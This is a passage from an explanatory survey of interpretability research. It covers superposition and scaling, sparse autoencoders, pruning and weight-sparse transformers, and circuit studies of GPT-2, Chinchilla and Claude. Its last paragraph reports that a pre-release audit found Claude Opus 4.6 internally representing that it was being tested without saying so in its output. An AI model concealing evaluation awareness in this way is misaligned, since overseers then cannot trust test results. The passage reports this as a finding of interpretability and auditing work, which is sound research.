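The number of skills therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, which grows faster than the number of neurons. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, estimate that the number of weights in the Chinchilla family of language models grows like the width to the power 2.52. The exponent is above 2 because wider models also have more layers. If each layer's neurons grow in proportion to the width, doubling the width has these effects:

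| Quantity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Weights | 5.7 |
| Skills | 5.7 |
| Neurons in the whole model | 2.9 |
| Skills per neuron | 2 |

By this estimate, bigger models are more crowded. But if each skill also needs a minimum number of training examples, a model of any size can learn only a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) from D examples. Once data is the limit, doubling the width adds no skills but nearly triples the number of neurons, so skills per neuron fall by about two thirds. The hypothesis therefore predicts more crowding if developers increase data along with size, and less if they increase only size.

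The prediction depends on each skill taking a fixed number of weights. This assumption fits the theoretical results on packing circuits, where capacity also grows with the number of weights. If each skill instead took a fixed number of neurons, the number of skills per neuron would stay the same. Skills that share features would also cause less crowding than the table suggests.

The hypothesis works well for parity tasks, but the evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, Michaud and colleagues found that some predictions improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. That could mean most predictions use several skills, or that skills aren't separate units. They also grouped 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model by which weights each one would change in training. Many groups matched a recognisable skill. Group sizes fell with rank as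 a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The hypothesis predicted −1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps.

### Less interference without fewer features

In the quantization model, a small model lacks the rarer skills. Liu and colleagues consider another possibility, that the small model represents everything but with more interference. They trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network stored only the most common features. Reversed weight decay, which pushed the length of every feature's direction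 towards one, produced strong superposition, in which the network stored nearly all the features.

Under weak superposition, the loss came from dropped features, as in the quantization model, and it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. Under strong superposition, the loss came from overlaps and fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, for a wide range of frequencies. Geometry explains the second result. As with the random directions discussed earlier, the overlaps depend on the width and hardly at all on the number of features. If n directions of length one are spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is

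(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m:

| Features | Width | Features per dimension | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.0020 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.00018 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.00020 |

The model in the last row is ten times as wide as the one in the first and has ten times as many features, so it still has 100 features per dimension. But any two features interfere only a tenth as much. A bigger model can therefore make fewer errors from interference while its neurons remain just as hard to label.

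Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the directions the model uses to predict the next token. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, and they calculated an exponent of −0.88 for the Chinchilla models.

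This is good evidence that language models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions. It doesn't show whether bigger models are more or less crowded overall, because the vocabulary doesn't grow with the number of skills. The 1/m pattern in the overlaps is weak evidence by itself, since random directions would produce it too. The agreement with the loss is more informative, but wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement must come from better processing in the layers, which their toy model doesn't include.

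They also found that toy models with stronger superposition had lower loss than others of the same width. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. If developers did this, models could become harder to read neuron by neuron even if they learned no new tasks.

### Changing the width and little else

A wider network usually has more weights, so it can both store more and compute more. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, separated neurons from weights as follows:

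1. Train a small network until it has almost stopped improving.
2. Replace each neuron with two, and divide its incoming weights between them so that they share no inputs.
3. Give both new neurons a copy of the old one's outgoing weights, then remove the smallest weights until the network has as many as before.
4. Continue training, and train the original network for the same extra time.

In their main task, the network received a list of bits and had to decide whether all the bits in at least one group of four were on. Each group, called a clause, counts as a feature. With eight clauses and eight neurons, the original network got 78.7% of answers right. After the split, accuracy rose to 99.4% when the bits of each clause stayed together and 88.7% when the researchers divided them at random.

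Even random splitting can reduce collisions. Two clauses can collide in a neuron only if it receives all eight of their bits, and a neuron with half the inputs receives all eight with a probability of about 1/256. Splitting doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128.

Kong and colleagues varied the number of clauses and the number of neurons separately. Splitting generally helped more when there were more clauses and less when there were more neurons, which is what we would expect if splitting relieves crowding. With eight neurons, the benefit levelled off at about 16 clauses. They found a similar pattern in networks trained to sort photographs into categories. At a fixed width, splitting helped more when there were more categories. The benefit shrank as networks got wider with the same categories, but shrank much less when the number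 of categories grew too.

These experiments separate size from the number of things to learn better than most, but adding clauses makes one task longer instead of adding tasks, and Kong and colleagues treat the number of categories only as a rough stand-in for the number of features. Another limitation is that they measured the benefit mainly by accuracy. They report that the neurons' weights became less alike, but splitting causes some of this automatically, because two neurons that share no inputs have a similarity of zero.

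Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how readable the neurons were. They trained 35 small language models on the same children's stories, in the same order, with between 256 and 16,384 neurons per layer. In some models, only the most active few neurons in each layer could pass on a signal. To score a neuron, they gave a language model the passages that activated it most and asked for a description. The language model then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Guessing at random gives 0.5. The averages over 100 neurons were:

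| Neurons per layer | Neurons allowed to be active | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | All | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | All | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | All | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making an ordinary model 32 times as wide made its neurons a little easier to read, even though the wider models also predicted the stories better. Limiting the number of active neurons helped much more. But the model with eight active neurons predicted the stories only about as well as the ordinary model with 1,024 neurons per layer, so getting readable neurons at that level of performance took eight times the width.

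Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of these sparse layers. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 neurons from the sparse one. Since the two layers do nearly the same job, this shows that compression alone can make neurons polysemantic, without any new tasks.

The effect of model size varies from feature to feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features, such as a text's language or a word's part of speech, in seven Pythia models trained on the same text, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained probes that could read only a few neurons and tested how many each feature needed. On average, bigger models represented these features with fewer neurons. As models grew, some features gained a neuron of their own, some split into narrower features, and many stayed the same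 or changed without a clear pattern.

Gurnee and colleagues used the same list of features for every model, so they couldn't count the new features that bigger models had learned. A neuron that detects French well may also respond to rare things that weren't on the list.

### Dictionaries with millions of features

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a way to count features without such a list. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Many dictionary entries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens:

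| Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Entries in use | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. Each dictionary left up to 35% of the variation in the layer's activations unexplained. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

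Whether a concept had its own entry depended mostly on how common it was. A dictionary with 12 million entries in use had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion entries in use to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Several broader entries can together describe a concept that lacks its own entry. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City.

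The number of entries therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Larger dictionaries included new concepts and divided old ones more finely, and the count showed no sign of levelling off. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether rare concepts were missing because they appeared too seldom in the model's training data or in the autoencoder's. The 30 million entries for Claude 3.5 Haiku don't show that it has 30 million features, or that its features are more crowded than those of a model with a smaller dictionary.

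A later test showed that even a dictionary of the right size can reproduce nearly all of a layer's activity without recovering the neurons that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of their sparse model, where they knew that 8,192 neurons produced the output, eight at a time. They gave the autoencoder 8,192 entries and allowed eight to be active. It reproduced the output with an error of about 4%, but the closest entry to each neuron's true direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

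### Do bigger models get better scores?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could interpret units in nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million weights. For each unit (a neuron or a channel of neurons), participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. They chose correctly about 80% of the time, and model size made no practical difference. Participants found none of the newer models easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

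The study also included two designs that were each trained in two versions, one on about one million labelled images and the other on 400 million images from the web. This comes close to testing broader data at a fixed size, and the average scores again barely differed. But the web versions learned to match images with captions instead of labels, so the training task changed along with the data. The test was also very easy, because the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply. A unit might score well on the easy version if one feature causes its strongest activations, even if it responds more weakly to many others.

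*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) compared more models by replacing the human participants with a program that judges how similar images are. The program's average scores for the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. Across 835 models, those that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Layers that were wide compared with the rest of their network tended to score higher for interpretability, although wide layers may also differ in other ways, such as depth.

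The researchers also followed one network through training, with its size and data fixed. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. So learning more can make units harder to interpret even if the network doesn't grow. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise, so the cause may not be crowding.

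According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), automated scoring for language models usually follows the steps Korznikov and colleagues used. But studies use different prediction tests, so their scores are hard to compare.

The trend can also differ for models designed to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a module of human-readable concepts to language models made only a small, fixed change to how performance scaled. All four of its interpretability measures improved as computing power increased a thousandfold. But more computing power usually means both a bigger model and more data, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

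### Which comparisons separate tasks from size

The studies hold different things fixed:

| Study | Size | What there is to learn | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Varies | Varies separately | Accuracy |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Width varies | Same stories | Automated scores |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Varies | Same text | Neurons needed per feature |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, web images | Fixed | More images and a different training task | Human scores |
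| Liu and colleagues, language models | Width and depth vary | Differs between families | Overlap and loss |
| Templeton and colleagues | One model | One model | Dictionary entries |

Only Kong and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the size of the model separately, and they didn't test whether people or programs could interpret the neurons. Korznikov and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues isolated the effect of model size by using the same training data. Both found that more capacity helps somewhat, but a bigger model also learns more skills from the same text. The studies of language-model loss and dictionary size can't show whether a model is hard to interpret because it is big or because it has learned many tasks.

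Researchers could answer this by extending Korznikov and colleagues' design. They could train networks of each width on children's stories alone and on the same number of stories mixed with code and encyclopedia articles. They could then score the neurons on the stories and check whether broader training lowers the scores and how much extra width restores them.

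## Attempts to cut a narrow model out of a general one

To compare narrow and general models, researchers can train both, or they can take a general model and delete everything that one task doesn't need. If each task has its own neurons, this should leave a small model that can still do the task, and deleting only that task's neurons should leave the other tasks intact. If tasks share neurons, deletion will damage the task researchers want to keep or leave parts of the others behind. This is a stricter test than counting shared neurons, because what remains has to work by itself.

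### Tasks that networks can't learn alone

Training the narrow model from scratch doesn't always work, though it seems simpler. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark show this with compositional multitask sparse parity. As in ordinary multitask sparse parity, control bits determine which task bits count. In the compositional version, no two tasks share task bits, and several control bits can be on at once, in which case the answer is the parity of all the selected tasks' bits.

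Suppose the task bits are 101101, and the three tasks use positions 1 and 4, positions 2 and 6, and positions 3 and 5:

| Control bits | Positions that count | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 2 and 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 3 and 5 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 111 | All six | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

The last row is a composite task. Its answer is also the parity of the three simple answers (0, 1 and 1), so a network that can do the simple tasks can combine three values instead of six.

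The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on four simple tasks, each using 4 of 64 task bits, and on the composite of all four. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks in equal proportion, 27 learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples, while none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone had learned it after 2 billion.

The networks probably compute the simple answers in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite task less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly, and making that layer wider didn't help. But they still learned the composite task faster with the simple tasks than two-layer networks did without them, so combining answers across layers isn't the whole explanation.

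Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task fairly contrived, and they note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. But Park's line-crossing task is similar, since networks learned it only alongside other map tasks. For tasks like these, researchers may have to train a broader model first and then narrow it.

### Pruning one family of tasks

To test whether such tasks can be cut apart, the researchers trained networks on two families. Each family contained three simple tasks and their composite, and the two families used different task bits. They then tried to keep the first family's composite task while deleting the second's:

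1. Remove one neuron, measure how much the loss on the wanted task changes, and put the neuron back. Repeat this for every neuron.
2. Delete neurons permanently, starting with those that changed the loss least.
3. Train the remaining network on the wanted task for 1,000 steps. This is too short to learn the task from nothing, so a network that recovers must have kept part of the mechanism.
4. Delete as many neurons as possible while the wanted task can still recover to 98% accuracy, then check whether the unwanted task can recover too.

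The unwanted task often partly recovered, so the two families were entangled. How entangled they were varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted task completely. All the networks learned the same tasks, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine how entangled they become.

Some neurons mattered for most tasks, including tasks from both families. This could partly be reuse, since both composite tasks end by taking the parity of the active simple answers, and one mechanism could do this for both.

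### A penalty that empties whole neurons

The researchers then tried to make the networks easier to cut by adding a group-sparsity penalty, also called the group lasso. The penalty treats all the weights into and out of a neuron as one group. It adds this term to the loss:

λ Σ √(sum of the squared weights in each group)

The sum runs over all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the squared weights of two neurons add up to 1. If one neuron has the whole total, the penalty is λ. If each has half, the penalty is 2√0.5 λ, or about 1.41λ. Ordinary weight decay would be the same in both cases, but the group penalty favours setting all of one neuron's weights to zero.

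The researchers applied the penalty for 10,000 steps while training only on the wanted composite task. They could then prune more neurons without losing that task, and they couldn't recover the unwanted task at any stage of pruning.

The penalty therefore concentrated the first task family in fewer neurons and erased the second. The 10,000 steps of extra training included no examples of the second family, so the penalty could shrink any weights that only that family needed. The network may also have forgotten some of the second family even without the penalty. The arithmetic networks that became more modular under a weight penalty kept training on all five rules, so they are better evidence that several tasks can coexist in separate parts of a network.

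### Handwritten digits and Python code

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark also compared ways of making small specialised models for more realistic tasks: pruning a large network, training a small one from scratch, and distillation, in which a small network learns to match the output probabilities of a large one.

The first task was to recognise even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The researchers required each small network to reach 97% on the even digits. Pruning generally needed fewer examples than the other methods to produce a network of a given size. It could also make smaller networks, since distillation and training from scratch didn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

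The second task was to predict the next token in Python documents. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, and then trained it further on Python. For a given size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a new model, with or without distillation from a larger Llama model. The comparison doesn't count the training that produced the general model.

Deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, so the results above are weak evidence that the general model had a Python part that pruning extracted. In one test, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions. After further training, the model pruned by importance matched the original's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one reached 1.301 at the same step.

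Poor importance scores could explain some of this. The scores were estimates from a method similar to attribution patching. They correlated with the measured effects of ablation at 0.80 for neurons, but at only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. Still, random pruning shows that a specialised model can perform well after retraining even when nobody has located the parts responsible for its task.

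The researchers also didn't test the pruned digit and Python models outside their narrow tasks, so we don't know how much of their general ability survived or whether the models were easier to interpret.

### Transformers with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections between neurons during training, rather than separating tasks afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They usually kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

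Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao adds that the method guarantees interactions that are sparse and free of interference weights, the misleading connections that make ordinary models hard to trace.

The researchers tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with everything outside the circuit held at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

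One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. Two neurons in the first layer responded to the opening mark. One was active for either kind, and the other was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second signal to the end of the string, where it determined the closing mark.

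A circuit for nested lists led to a prediction about the whole model. The circuit detected opening brackets and averaged this signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to miss the nesting. The unpruned model and dense models of similar ability all failed in this way. The sparse model's circuit therefore helped predict how dense models behave, although they could fail in the same way for a different reason.

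Gao and colleagues chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work. Circuits for more complex tasks still contained neurons that served several purposes. All the models learned only from Python code, which is narrower than a general language model's training text but still requires many skills. Since the sparse and dense models learned from the same kind of data, the difference in circuit size doesn't come from the number of tasks.

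### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description could explain one weight across all kinds of text, not just on a chosen task. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is a number". The rule counted as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

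These are the shares of nonzero weights whose rules worked reliably on new text:

| Model | Training text | Weights explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | Short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | Same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | Broad mixture | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text. Connection sparsity made a large difference, although most nonzero weights in the sparse model still had no reliable description. The low figure for Pythia-70M can't be attributed to its broader training text, since its design also differs from the others'. Dense models also have many more nonzero weights, and hardly any of those tested had a large effect on their own.

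### What sparse connections cost

For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The main drawback is that Gao and colleagues estimate their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. They also couldn't scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and a November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still describes this as a challenge.

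Limiting the number of active neurons may take fewer resources. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that their models trained on children's stories need only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons per layer is cut from 64 to eight. For 14 of the 15 prompts they examined, a circuit of at most 50 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's prediction. They haven't shown that this trade-off holds for large models trained on a broad mixture of text.

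Another approach adds sparse connections to a model that has already been trained. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. Researchers can switch these units on and off to look for circuits. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in models with up to 27 billion weights. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated, so they had to train the remaining values further. Their circuits needed fewer connections than equally accurate circuits from trained replacements such as transcoders. The method stays close to the original weights, but a matrix can be factorised in many ways, so its units aren't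 necessarily the ones the model uses.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can do a task correctly without showing how the full model does it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) pruned weight-sparse models trained on short stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. It then applied the same kind of pruning to a task the model had no reason to know, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. A real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

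Deleting nodes can create this behaviour because it removes some influences on the answer and leaves others unopposed. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can find a set to delete that produces almost any result. The larger size of the nonsense circuit is mildly reassuring, but small size alone doesn't show that a circuit existed before pruning.

Drori also studied sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". He pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these, a circuit can choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. Many pruned circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the original model was right 81% of the time. Those circuits had evidently left out the method the model used.

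Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He thinks using averages might give more faithful circuits, though they would also be larger. He stresses that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and don't count against sparse training itself. A commenter on his post suggests ablating random subsets of the nodes outside a circuit, instead of all of them at once, so that pruning can't depend on one particular combination of deletions.

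### Studying one subject in an unchanged model

Researchers can also leave the general model unchanged and narrow the text they use to analyse it. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2, an open language model, using only about 195,000 medical question-and-answer examples (50 million tokens). Each autoencoder has a dictionary with a limited number of features, and with this training text it doesn't need any for poetry or computer code.

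The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variation in the layer's activations than general-purpose dictionaries with similar settings. They included entries for infectious mononucleosis and hair cells in the ear, while examples from a general dictionary included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The medical dictionaries' errors were smaller and harder to predict from the activations with a linear formula, which suggests that these dictionaries missed fewer simple features.

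O'Neill and colleagues conclude that researchers should train dictionaries for specific domains instead of continually enlarging general ones. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) explores adapting existing dictionaries to new domains.

The model's weights and activations are the same whichever dictionary researchers use, so the better results aren't evidence that the model keeps medicine separate from other subjects. An entry that is active only for mononucleosis in medical text could also respond to something unrelated in a novel, and researchers using a medical dictionary would have no reason to check. Such a dictionary is therefore more useful for explaining how a model answers medical questions than for ruling out other uses of the same features.

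### Whether the original model was separable

Training can produce separate parts from very different starting points. In the earlier example, a layer rotates two features by 45 degrees, so each neuron mixes both. If each feature serves one task, the tasks already use separate directions, and training could simply align those directions with neurons. In a more crowded layer, training might have to discard some features or build a new mechanism. Researchers who examined only the finished networks could find one task per neuron in both cases.

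In the parity networks, the unwanted task often survived pruning before researchers applied the group penalty, but never afterward. Training with the penalty had changed the network, so the later result doesn't show that the tasks were separate in the original. To test the original, researchers would have to delete parts without retraining and check both the wanted task and the others. If they do retrain, they should compare the result with random pruning.

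Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an unchanged dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", simple functions that translate activations between the two models at each layer. In the sparse model, they found the signal for whether a string opened with a single or double quote and changed it to indicate the other mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with that other mark rose steeply. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

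This is more direct evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark along a direction that researchers can change. But it doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit, or that changing this direction has no effect on other tasks. The researchers call these results preliminary.

Some recent work suggests that ordinary networks need less untangling than researchers assumed. Arora and colleagues found small circuits made of ordinary neurons in a language model, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that such neurons are sparse units whose behaviour people can describe briefly and predict. Cammarata's informal research essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model,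 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the unreadable neurons in that layer came from the network's design, not from how much it had to learn. But readable neurons can still serve several tasks, so deleting the neurons used for one task could impair other tasks, even in a network that researchers understand well.

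## How methods proven on narrow models have fared on general ones

Most interpretability researchers study general models whole, using the methods that worked on narrow ones. The best-known cases range from a network with one task, which researchers explained almost completely, to commercial models, where they explain one prompt or one behaviour at a time.

### The adding network and a rival algorithm

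The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 is still the usual example of full success. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the task with 55 + 71, which makes 126, or 13 once the total wraps round. The network finds the answer in three steps:

1. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, turn the inputs a and b into the angles A = 2πka/113 and B = 2πkb/113, and store the sine and cosine of each.
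2. Combine these into the sine and cosine of A + B, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), add up the scores for all the frequencies, and choose the highest.

For c = 13, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 14 scores 0.998 at frequency 1 but −0.65 at frequency 41. Each frequency has different near misses, so a few frequencies together single out 13.

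Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by deleting frequencies from the network. As predicted, removing every frequency except the few in the explanation did little harm, and removing only those few ruined the network's performance. They also made the two deletions throughout training. The effects changed steadily before the network grokked, which showed progress that could not be seen in its accuracy on new sums.

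Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can add in a different way. As *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises their result, the networks arrange the numbers in circles and then use one of two algorithms, "Clock" or "Pizza". Clock is the algorithm above. Pizza skips the multiplication in the second step and takes the average of the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at angle (A + B)/2, and doubling that angle gives A + B. Its distance from the centre is

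|cos((A − B)/2)|

When the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the center and has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies. The algorithm a network learned depended on details such as its width and how strongly it used attention, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

The circles look the same in Clock and Pizza networks, so a researcher who found them in one network and then in another could easily have assumed that both used the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the solutions, so whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. Predicting where a particular network is least confident requires the more detailed description, because only Pizza's output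 weakens when the two inputs are at opposite points on the circle.

Even the shared part may not apply far beyond modular addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies related operations, points out that Fourier transforms (the decomposition into frequencies used here) are specific to that task.

### One behaviour in a language model

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues pursued the same goal in GPT-2 small, a general language model with about 120 million weights. They studied indirect object identification, the names task described earlier, in which the model has to say who received something. The circuit they found used 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, including the inhibition heads and mover heads.

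"Interpretability in the Wild" set three tests for its circuit. The circuit should do the task by itself, every part should contribute, and deleting any set of heads should affect the circuit and the full model alike. On the first test, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. It did less well on the third. Most deletions affected the circuit and the model similarly, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose deletion affected them very differently.

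When the researchers removed the heads that copy the name, other heads that had contributed little began copying it instead. This self-repair makes deletion hard to interpret, because removing an important part may not reduce the model's performance.

The explanation covers sentences built from a small number of templates. It describes only attention heads and leaves the MLP blocks in place, unexplained. GPT-2 small can do many other things that the circuit wasn't meant to account for.

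In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model almost 600 times as large, answers multiple-choice questions. They examined only how the model outputs the letter that matches the correct answer, not how it determines which answer is correct. The standard methods, including activation patching, worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produced the letter.

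The model's size did not stop the researchers from finding the relevant heads, but working out what those heads compute was harder. One group of heads attended to the letter of the correct option, and the researchers proposed that these heads look for "the nth item in a list". For ordinary questions labelled A to D, they could compress the signals the heads use to a few dimensions with no loss of performance, and the proposal fitted reasonably well. When they broadened the prompts slightly by replacing the labels with random letters, the proposal explained only part of what the heads did.

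### Tracing one prompt at a time

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, doesn't require researchers to choose a behaviour with a neat template. It works on one prompt:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, built from a large, sparse dictionary of features.
2. Run the prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
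3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and keep the strongest links.
4. Group related features by hand, then suppress or strengthen a group in the original model to see whether the output changes as the links predict.

For the sum 36 + 59, the method found one path that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit from 6 and 9. Neither path is the Clock algorithm, although finding the last digit is addition modulo 10. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the second line, and suppressing one changed how the line ended.

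Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why a head attended where it did. It also took researchers several hours to understand the links for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the result describes only that prompt.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests the alternative, which is to describe every connection in a way that holds for all prompts. The model has only one layer, like the adding network, but its 2.9 million weights were trained on ordinary text. The researchers rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions and features. Some of these made no sense. For example, the largest connection from the token "IN" to a next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

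The researchers could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect on the language model's output with almost no loss of accuracy, but the helpful connections that remained still outnumbered the original model's weights. The adding network has the same number of layers, yet it reduces to a formula with a few frequencies. This is one of the closer comparisons between a narrow and a general network, and it shows that a language model can be hard to summarise without being deep. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks, because the two networks also differ in size and because addition, unlike English, follows an exact rule. The researchers also suspect that a better choice of features would shorten the description of the language model.

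### Reading frontier models without their circuits

Much of the 2026 work on the most capable models identifies what a model represents but not how the model computes it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies were rewarded according to how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. The researchers had to confirm these cases with other methods because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable.

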